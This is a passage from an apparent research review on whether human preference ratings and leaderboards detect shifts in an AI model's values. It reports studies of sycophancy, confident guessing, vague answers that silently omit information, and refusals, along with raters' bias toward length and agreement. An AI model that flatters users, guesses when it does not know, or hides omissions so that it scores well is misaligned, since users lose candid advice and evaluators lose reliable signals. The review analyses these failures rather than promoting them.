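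Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures how often models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, on which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly:

wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

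A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer would score 100%, regardless of how much it knew. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the new GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although its score on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability had risen by five points.

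A higher rate doesn't always mean that a model's values have changed. A model may give a wrong answer because it mistakenly thinks it knows, which is a failure of self-knowledge rather than candour. The rate can also rise when a model learns more, if the questions it still misses are the ones it is most likely to guess at. Gemini 4 Carbon, the newer model, answers 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon. But it also gives more wrong answers overall, about 5 in every 100 questions compared with about 2 for Argon.

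The effect of guessing is easier to see in the number of right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can estimate how Opus 5.5 reached its score of 48. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Carbon gets about 58 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 54. Opus gives about 7 more right answers and about 13 more wrong ones, so it's the better choice if a right answer does more than about 1.9 times as much good as a wrong answer does harm. That may be true for pub trivia, but it's unlikely for drug doses.

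When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Raters who can't recognise wrong answers can't penalise them either. To them, Opus would seem to answer about 82 questions out of 100 and Carbon about 63. Hosking and colleagues' raters penalised refusals more than anything else, so raters would probably prefer the model that guesses more, though nobody has run this comparison with human raters.

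Length and headings can distract raters from an unrelated change in values. A loss of candour is harder to separate from style, because a model that stops admitting ignorance will also sound more confident. As with refusals, correcting for assertiveness would remove the unfair advantage of a confident tone, but also part of a real difference in values.

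## Agreement with the user

A model can also become less candid by telling users what they hope to hear. Suppose the user with the secret debt adds, "I can clear it on my own in eight months" and "telling my partner would only upset them". A chatbot could agree with either remark because it is true, or respond kindly without agreeing. It could also be sycophantic, which means agreeing with or praising users when they need a correction or a qualification.

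### Warranted agreement, warmth and sycophancy

If the user earns enough to clear the balance in eight months, a response that agrees with the plan is correct, and raters should prefer it to one that invents problems. Adding "That sounds like a lot to carry alone" makes the response warmer, which is a matter of style. But suppose the couple are about to apply for a mortgage together, and the response calls silence the considerate choice without mentioning that the application may reveal the debt. This is sycophancy, and it is a matter of substance because the user would probably act differently without it.

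*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the example of a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's ratings. The anger is reasonable and deserves sympathy, but a response that also encourages the plan endorses fake reviews. A better response is just as sympathetic but recommends a single honest review with supporting documents.

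A model can also be sycophantic by leaving something out. In another of their examples, a user wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, and the model objects. The user insists that they have done their research and only want help finding a good rate. The model replies "fair enough" and suggests where to compare rates. Those suggestions may be sound, and a rater who reads only this last response sees a direct answer, but the model has dropped its objection.

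Sycophancy is a matter of values because it puts the user's approval ahead of something else. In the loan example, approval comes ahead of honesty about a risk. In the other two examples, it also comes ahead of the interests of people who aren't in the conversation and can't object, such as the landlord or the partner. If a new version of a model makes this choice more often than the old one, its values have changed, even if both are equally warm.

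### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read one reply. In the sycophantic replies, GPT-4o sided with the poster. For the others, the researchers had GPT-4o keep its style but argue, as the Reddit readers had, that the poster was wrong. One of these experiments also varied warmth, using versions of each reply in the tone of a close friend. The other told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns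 discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed average ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +9% | +62% | -28% |
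| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +15% | +43% | -21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +9% | +25% | -10% |

People often quote only the 9% figure, which comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The preprint covered the first and third experiments, and the journal version, which has the same title, added the second.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, yet participants frequently described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

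Warmth mattered much less. The close-friend tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by largely the same team, found a different pattern in votes on ordinary responses. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, the preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This may be because the two responses in such datasets rarely take opposite sides, unlike the replies in the experiments. When both accept the user's framing, raters can choose between them only by their manner.

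The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are limited as evidence about ratings because each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between them. There was also no neutral reply, so the 9% is the difference between telling people they were right and telling them they were wrong, and part of it may be a penalty for criticism. (The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.) In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the agreement was probably warranted.

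*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) addresses both weaknesses. The researchers had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and formatting. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. Participants then picked the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

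People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many participants could apparently distinguish a chatbot that was pleasant to talk to from one that gave good advice, and when asked which conversation to continue, they chose the more pleasant one. Asking which advice was better might have produced a different result.

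The neutral chatbot may also have been colder. To make it neutral, the researchers used a second step to remove any remaining validating or affirming language from each response, which could easily have removed some warmth too.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of these chatbots or to none for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and were more willing to act on its advice. When the researchers analyzed that advice, they found it was also more self-focused and less considerate of other people. A developer who looked only at the helpfulness scores would have seen the sycophantic chatbot as an improvement.

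### What votes reward

In these experiments, researchers either selected sycophantic replies or instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic. Whether ordinary ratings favour agreement is a separate question. The usual source for the claim that they do is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being picked. No single feature changed it by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences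 was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored more truthful responses.

Matching a user's belief isn't sycophantic if the belief is correct. The regression partly accounted for this by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but it still gave agreement the same weight whether the user's belief was true or false.

A second test by Sharma and colleagues did use false beliefs. They showed crowd workers two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. The sycophantic responses were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Raters usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They had no internet access, so some who chose the sycophantic response may have believed it.

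Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their study around the difference between warranted and unwarranted agreement. They used a language model as a grader. It first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, and records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a mistake could do. It then rates the response to each claim on a seven-point scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules combine these results to determine whether the response agreed when it should have pushed back, or pushed back against a valid claim.

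On 299 test responses, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it probably overcounts it.

The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human choices. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena voters chose between responses to requests they had written. Community Alignment, which was created to study how values differ, contains choices among four responses by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

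| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps had the same direction when two other language models did the grading. The gaps are modest partly because many pairs contain two equally agreeable responses and so can't show a preference. Without those pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. By comparison, an extra unit of length on Arena gives a win rate of about 56%. The gaps aren't corrected for length or tone, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for style.

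Much of this preference for agreement is reasonable. Preferred responses agreed inappropriately only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 on Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. On Arena they were also 4.1 points less likely to challenge a valid claim. Arena voters seem to avoid chatbots that wrongly contradict them more than they seek out ones that wrongly agree.

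The results change when the researchers sort the pairs by the kind of claim the user made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters clearly favoured agreement with valid factual claims and hardly favoured agreement with invalid moral ones, as sensible raters would. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that resisted an invalid moral claim. Arena voters, however, favoured agreement more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The study therefore corrects the broad claim that human raters reward flattery, but supports the narrower claim that Arena voters reward agreement with bad moral judgements.

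The 23.4 figure is rough. The researchers report only categories with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one is close to that minimum, chance could move the gap by about 13 points in either direction. Even then, the gap would be well above zero.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question another part of the usual account, that preference training makes models sycophantic. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But even if raters didn't cause the sycophancy, they can still fail to catch it. As Sharma and colleagues point out, training against a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should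 have removed it.

### Whether the rater is the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because the raters had different roles. An Arena voter picks whichever response they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. If so, Arena voters could prefer a sycophantic response that annotators would not choose.

The other studies fit this explanation. The participants who rated sycophantic replies more highly, or chose the sycophantic chatbot, were judging responses about their own lives or had just imagined themselves in the user's place. The crowd workers who usually preferred to see a misconception corrected didn't hold it themselves. The raters in the controlled pairs described earlier judged responses to other people's prompts and showed no clear preference for agreement.

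On Arena, the voter and the user are the same person, whereas in HH-RLHF crowd workers only played the user. When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap reversed to -3.5 on Arena, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response, while in HH-RLHF it was +6.7. The gap on Arena grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when a mistake would do little harm to 16.3 when it could do serious harm, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want reassurance most when an important decision is their own, but become more careful when it is someone else's.

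These results don't prove that the raters' role causes the difference, because the datasets also differ in topics, responses and people, and none of these studies showed the same pairs to raters in different roles. Language doesn't explain the small overall gap in Community Alignment, since the gap was only +0.7 among its English-language comparisons. Its approach also didn't stop flattery from influencing raters, as its American annotators favoured the more agreeable response to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points.

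In the debt example, the grader could check the remark about clearing the balance in eight months against the user's income. "Telling my partner would only upset them" is harder to check. The grader would probably label it contested, but might call it value-based, in which case the ideal response would neither endorse nor challenge it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover advice or value questions that have no reference answer. A count of inappropriate agreement could therefore miss the change from the old version, which recommends telling the partner, to the new one, which agrees with keeping quiet.

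The agreeability gaps still suggest how the two versions would do. The gap for contested moral claims on Arena was 19.6 points, so the more agreeable response won about 60% of the unequal pairs if this category had no ties, and about 70% if ties were as common as on Arena overall. The same calculation gives 52% to 55% for Community Alignment. The new version could therefore win comfortably among people asking about their own secrets and nearly draw among annotators who were thinking about values.

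Arena's style control wouldn't remove this advantage, because it doesn't measure agreement. As with assertiveness, adding agreement to the formula would overcorrect, because it would also lower the score of a model that correctly tells the user the eight-month plan will work.

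## The weight of safety, ethics and values in ratings

If raters cared far more about safety and ethics than about style, a change in a model's values would show in its ratings, however long or agreeable its responses were. Testing this requires measuring the effects of both style and substance on the same set of ratings. Safety and ethics are harder to measure than style, and on most prompts two responses don't differ in them at all. A low estimate of their weight could therefore mean that raters care little about them, that they were measured poorly, or that the responses rarely differed in them.

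### Stated priorities and actual scores

Before talking to any model, PRISM participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, helpfulness had the highest average (89.6), followed by being factual (88.7), good writing (86.8) and safety (80.5). Reflecting the participant's own values came last, at 54.2. Participants disagreed most about safety and values.

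The participants then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response and estimated how each was related to the score. They compared only responses to the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the difference in score, in points on the 1 to 100 scale, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, which is roughly a typical difference between responses to the same prompt.

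| Feature of the text | Points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few visible defects) | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal phrases | -2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, as it did among the style features on Arena. Caution phrases had almost no weight, with a margin of error of only about a third of a point.

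The weights depend on how often a feature varies as well as on how much people mind it. If one response in ten contained a refusal phrase, the difference between having one and having none would be more than three standard deviations, or about 7 points. An actual refusal could therefore count against a response more than being unusually short.

The table leaves out most of what determines a score. Which model wrote a response and the response's position explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. If participants rewarded sound advice or good ethics, most of that effect is either in the differences between models, mixed with everything else that makes one model better than another, or in the three quarters of the variation that the analysis doesn't explain.

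Later in each conversation, participants scored pairs of responses from the same model, which is closer to comparing two versions of a model. In these comparisons, the weight of length fell to 1.84 points and the penalty for refusal phrases fell to 0.81. In conversations about controversial subjects, the weight of length was 1.68 points higher than in other conversations, and the penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller. People discussing abortion or immigration may accept that a chatbot declines to take sides, but they also seem to want a longer answer.

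### Indifferent raters or poor measures?

The zero for caution phrases has two possible explanations. Raters may not care about safety when they score a response, whatever they said beforehand. Or they may care, and counting phrases such as "be careful" may be a bad way to measure it.

Chen and colleagues tested this by asking whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They first used text features meant to represent the seven qualities, such as caution phrases for safety and the density of names and numbers for being factual. On average, a higher stated priority added 0.00 points to the weight of the matching feature. Taken alone, this result suggests people don't know what they want or don't act on it.

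The researchers then replaced the text features with other people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite response on each quality. The researchers split the participants at random, used one half's ratings to estimate how safe, factual or creative each model seemed, and tested the other half's scores against these estimates. When people gave a quality higher priority, its weight in their scores now rose by 0.85 points. For example, people who valued factual answers more gave relatively higher scores to models that the other half had found factual.

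Indifferent raters could not produce this pattern. A general preference for the better models does not fully explain it either, because each priority matched the profile for its own quality. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average effect was -0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing in the same kind of test. The correct pairing still gave 0.29 after they removed the general impression of quality that all seven profiles shared.

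The text features matched people's perceptions poorly. Participants did not see responses with more caution phrases as safer, or those with more names and numbers as more factual. This makes sense, since a warning can be vital in an answer about mixing medicines but a nuisance in one about boiling eggs. Counting caution phrases doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a reward for one could cancel out a penalty for the other.

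So the zero is better evidence of a problem with the measure than of a problem with the raters, though it doesn't rule out the latter. Each profile averages over many people, so it is steadier than a feature of a single text, and that alone may explain some of its advantage. The 0.85 is also an average over all seven qualities, so safety may follow the pattern less closely than the others. The profiles also record people's perceptions of the models. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual, so someone who means to reward factual answers may still be rewarding length.

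Participants who said it was important for a model to reflect their values gave less weight to length, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of importance. This suggests that people who look for values in a response are slightly less influenced by its length, but the researchers hadn't predicted the result, so it needs to be replicated.

### Common preferences and rare ones

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, cover many more traits of a response, including several that concern harm and ethics. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read pairs of responses and say which one showed each of 40 traits more, or that the trait didn't apply. They then checked how often the human vote went to the same response. Their measure, which they call strength, combines the two:

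strength = (2 × share of votes for the response with more of the trait - 1) × share of pairs in which the trait applies

A trait that applied to every pair and always won would score 1, and one that always lost would score -1. A score near zero can mean that voters don't care about the trait or that it seldom comes up.

In 10,000 English-language Arena comparisons from the summer of 2024, the traits with the highest scores were more structured formatting (0.17), greater verbosity (0.16), greater factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). Voters disfavoured responses that were more concise (-0.09), had an avoidant tone (-0.07), acknowledged more limits or uncertainty (-0.05) or refused (-0.05). Less harmful information and more ethical considerations were also among the 40 traits, but neither was among the five most favoured or the five most disfavoured.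 Their scores therefore lie between -0.03 and 0.10, below those for formatting, verbosity and correctness.

It would be a mistake to conclude that voters were indifferent to harm, as one rare trait makes clear. The trait "is more offensive" applied to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. In those pairs, the more offensive response won about 87% of the decisive votes, but the strength is only (2 × 0.87 - 1) × 0.007, or 0.005. Structured formatting applied to 7,082 pairs and won about 62% of them, which gives 0.17. By this measure, formatting matters more than thirty times as much as offensiveness, although voters had a far stronger preference about offensiveness wherever it arose. (Many of the 70 users had probably asked for something rude, so that the tamer response was a refusal or a poor joke.)

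Findeis and colleagues chose this measure so that traits that are informative about a whole dataset would rank first. That emphasis is wrong for detecting a change in values. A new tendency to excuse deception might affect one conversation in two hundred, and its strength would then be only 0.005 even if every voter reacted to it the same way.

The figure for correctness is less certain than those for style. To check Gemini's labels, two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand. When they and Gemini both judged one response more verbose, they chose the same one 95% of the time. For factual correctness they agreed only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Gemini also tended to judge the longer and better structured response more correct, so part of the 0.11 for correctness may reflect a preference for length and structure. The measure also treats each trait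 separately, so the scores for verbosity and structure overlap.

The same method compares experts with non-experts. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, two expert annotators, two non-expert annotators and GPT-4 Turbo each judged every pair.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
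| More concise | -0.26 to -0.27 | -0.31 to -0.32 | -0.32 |

Experts leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. The largest gap on any of the 40 traits was 0.08, between the first group of experts and GPT-4 Turbo on verbosity. On harm and ethics, the groups differed by at most 0.06. These small gaps could still hide a real difference, because a trait that applies to 1% of pairs can only score between -0.01 and 0.01 for any group.

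Findeis and colleagues found much the same preferences for verbosity, confidence and correctness on PRISM as on Arena, even though PRISM's participants often talked about their values or about controversial subjects. The differences they highlight are PRISM participants' preferences for more polite and less casual language.

### What moves a clinician's vote

Unlike these two analyses, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements of how safe each response was. The judgements came from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians see two unnamed models' responses to a clinical question, choose the better one, and score both from -2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries took part, and 5,168 comparisons had all the ratings needed for the main analysis.

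The researchers fitted two regressions to predict each vote. One used the differences in harmlessness and accuracy, and the other used what they call surface features (length, rated clarity and rated completeness). They compared the two with McFadden's pseudo-R², which runs from 0 for a regression that does no better than a coin toss to 1 for one that predicts every vote with certainty.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
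|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation of the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

(The last column translates the pseudo-R² into a geometric average of the probabilities. A coin toss would give 50%.)

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. Surface features alone give a fit of 0.588 and safety ratings alone give 0.551, but this difference of 0.037 is small compared with the overlap between the two. If they explained separate parts of the votes, their combined fit would be 1.139, which is more than the maximum, but it is actually 0.731. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the fit by only 0.143, and adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises it by 0.180. The remaining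 0.408, or 56% of what the full regression explains, could be attributed to either.

The overlap is no surprise, because a response that omits a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe. So completeness is partly a matter of substance, and clarity can be too, if unclear wording might lead a doctor to misread a dose. Length is the only one of the three surface features that is plainly style, and the only one that doesn't depend on the clinician's opinion. The study therefore can't show that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

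Another of its results counts against that claim. Clinicians scored the response they preferred higher for harmlessness than its rival in 54% of votes, the same in 42%, and lower in only 4.0%. So when they saw a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the response they rated less harmful about 93% of the time. They scored the preferred response lower for accuracy in only 2.1% of votes, and when they saw a difference in accuracy, they preferred the response they rated more accurate about 97% of the time.

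Elhassan and colleagues put more emphasis on the 46.0% of votes in which the preferred response was no better on harmlessness, arguing that these votes provide no positive evidence about safety. That is true, but nearly all of them are ties, in which a clinician who cared only about harmlessness would have had no reason to prefer either response. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred response was no better on any safety criterion. Those votes must have been based on something else, and they count as much in a leaderboard as votes about a lethal dose.

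All of these figures may make the clinicians look like better judges than they are, because each clinician supplied both the vote and the ratings. The halo effect may have led them to rate the response they preferred as safer, clearer and more complete. A danger that a clinician missed would affect neither their vote nor their harmlessness score. The 93% therefore shows only that clinicians' votes are consistent with their own view of safety, which could be wrong.

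OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had the highest Bradley-Terry score, but clinicians gave it a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, failed in 7.2%. This gives some reason for concern, but the models didn't face the same cases, so GPT-OSS may have had harder ones.

The figure for refusal and escalation is near zero for the same reason as the figure for offensiveness on Arena. Only a few percent of the responses refused or escalated, so these features could explain hardly any votes, even if clinicians felt strongly about every instance.

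### Refusals and how they are worded

Refusals are the most visible way in which a model's values affect an answer, and raters consistently dislike them. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and found that refusals on ethical grounds won less often than both ordinary responses and refusals on technical grounds, such as being unable to open a link. According to a later summary by Kireyev, ordinary responses won 36% of the time and ethical refusals 8%, though Kireyev notes that the analysis doesn't adjust for differences between the prompts. A vote against a refusal may mean that the model should have helped with a harmless request, or that the voter wanted something the model was right to withhold.

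Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment that separates the wording of a refusal from the reason for the request. They had GPT-4o draft neutral-sounding questions, each with a harmless and a harmful motive. They then checked with human annotators that the motives were clear and chose 20 questions. "How do vaccines work?", for example, might come from a medical student or from someone preparing a speech that falsely calls vaccines ineffective. The 480 American participants took on these roles and read responses from GPT-4o, each written in one of five ways: a full answer, a one-sentence refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that suggested something related, or a vague answer that left out the useful details without admitting it. They rated each response on several seven-point scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

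Raters used one scale to judge how ethically appropriate the response was, given the motive. Full answers averaged 5.96. A blunt refusal scored 2.36 points lower, a refusal with a suggestion 1.71 lower, a refusal with an explanation 1.45 lower, and a vague answer only 0.62 lower. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in these judgements, while the motive explained 0.04%.

That last figure hides two opposing effects, so participants look as if they didn't care whether they were helping a student or a fraud. The following averages combine the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' regressions.

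| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Vague answer | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with explanation | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Refusal with suggestion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Blunt refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When the motive was harmful, participants rated answers as slightly less appropriate and refusals as more appropriate, with blunt refusals gaining a full point. These two effects nearly cancel out in the overall figure. The shifts were too small to change the order of the ratings. Even in the role of someone with bad intentions, participants judged a full answer more ethical than any refusal.

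This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it may seem. The questions were innocuous, the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, and anyone could look up how vaccines work. A reasonable person might think a chatbot should answer such questions whatever the user's motive. We can't tell from the experiment how people would rate a refusal to help with something dangerous in itself. Participants may also not have stayed in role, and each judged only one response at a time.

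The experiment does establish that wording strongly affects a judgement that is supposed to be about ethics. For example, three versions of a model might give full answers to most of these questions, but the first bluntly refuses 10 in 100, the second refuses 16 with an explanation, and the third gives vague answers to 38. On these figures, all three would lose about 0.24 points on average, so their ratings for ethical appropriateness would be almost the same. The second version refuses 60% more often than the first, which is a considerable change in values, but its better wording would hide that change from the ratings.

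The third version is also worse because it leaves out information without telling users. Participants still rated these vague answers slightly higher for transparency than refusals that gave a reason. Compared with a full answer, the vague answers lost 0.94 points and the explained refusals lost 1.10. Zheng and colleagues recommend vague answers as the best way to combine safety with a good experience. But a model that switched from explained refusals to vague answers would become less candid, and its ratings for both ethics and transparency would rise.

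People may also prefer a false answer to an admission that the model can't answer. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers), and least satisfied with refusals. An explanation raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 but didn't change the order.

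The evidence so far concerns what people say about refusals, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what they do next. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, it can refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. For example, in two logged conversations with the open model Vicuna-13B, users sent the same request for a speech in the style of a gangster. The model refused once and complied once, and only the user who got the speech wrote back. Kireyev used cases like this, and adjusted statistically for each prompt's content and riskiness, to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message.

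The study covers 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Of the 13 estimates precise enough to use, seven showed a clear loss, from 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13B, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only about 3 points and not clearly different from zero. People who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the response.

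The loss from a refusal also depends on the user. With GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky requests. One group of GPT-3.5 users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev found that 78% of their messages with any text repeated or escalated the refused request. Developers who look at usage during an A/B test could mistake this persistence for satisfaction. More commonly, refusals make users more likely to leave, and developers could then mistake a justified refusal for a fault because a departure looks the same in the data either way.

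The wording of a refusal seems to affect users' behaviour as well as their ratings. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. Kireyev offers this only as a first check, and the short and long refusals may have followed different kinds of request. The result fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that people object less to a refusal when it comes with an explanation. A new version could therefore refuse more often and still keep as many users if its refusals were longer.

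## How a value change drops out of an overall score

A vote records which response won, not why, so a change in values can affect some votes and still leave the total looking normal. To work out when this happens, suppose that the old and new versions of a model are equally accurate and differ only in style and values. The Bradley-Terry model with a style term then reduces to:

log(P/(1-P)) = b_s·s + b_v·v

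P is the probability that a rater picks the new version's response. The left side is the log-odds of that choice, which is zero when raters are equally likely to pick either version and positive when they are more likely to pick the new one. For a given prompt, s is the difference in style, such as how much longer the new response is, and v is 1 if the difference in the versions' values changes the substance of the response and 0 if it doesn't. The weights b_s and b_v measure how strongly each difference affects raters' choices, and b_v is negative if raters dislike the value change.

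For the question about the secret debt, s is positive because the new response is longer and warmer, and v is 1 because it suggests keeping quiet. For a question about boiling eggs, s may be just as large, but v is 0.

A value change can disappear from the overall score in five ways. A change in style can offset or outweigh its effect. The value change can be absent from the responses to nearly every prompt. Raters can give it no weight, or some can reward it while others penalize it, so that their ratings cancel out. Finally, style and values can always change together, so the score can't separate their effects.

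### Style outweighs the change

If style adds 0.25 to the log-odds that raters prefer the new version and the value change subtracts 0.25, the two versions split the votes evenly, as if nothing had changed. If style adds more than that, the new version wins even though raters dislike the value change. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of this net effect more precise. Comparing responses of equal style sets the style difference, s, to zero, leaving only the effect of the value change, b_v.

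One extra unit of length on Arena adds about 0.25 to a response's log-odds of winning, which could hide only a mild dislike of a value change. But raters in the controlled pairs described earlier chose the more structured response about 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.2). If a value change lowered that by 1.0, the log-odds would be 1.2 and the new version would still win 77% of the votes.

Style may also affect raters' votes more on some subjects than others. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 22% higher odds of winning across all topics, but 36% higher on health, 44% on law and 64% on politics. Value-laden prompts are probably common in those three subjects. The single-topic estimates are exploratory,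 though, and some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

The formula assumes that enough style can make up for anything. It doesn't fit a rater who rejects any response that recommends deceiving a partner, however well organised the response is. If many raters are like that, style will hide less of a value change than the formula predicts.

### The change affects few prompts

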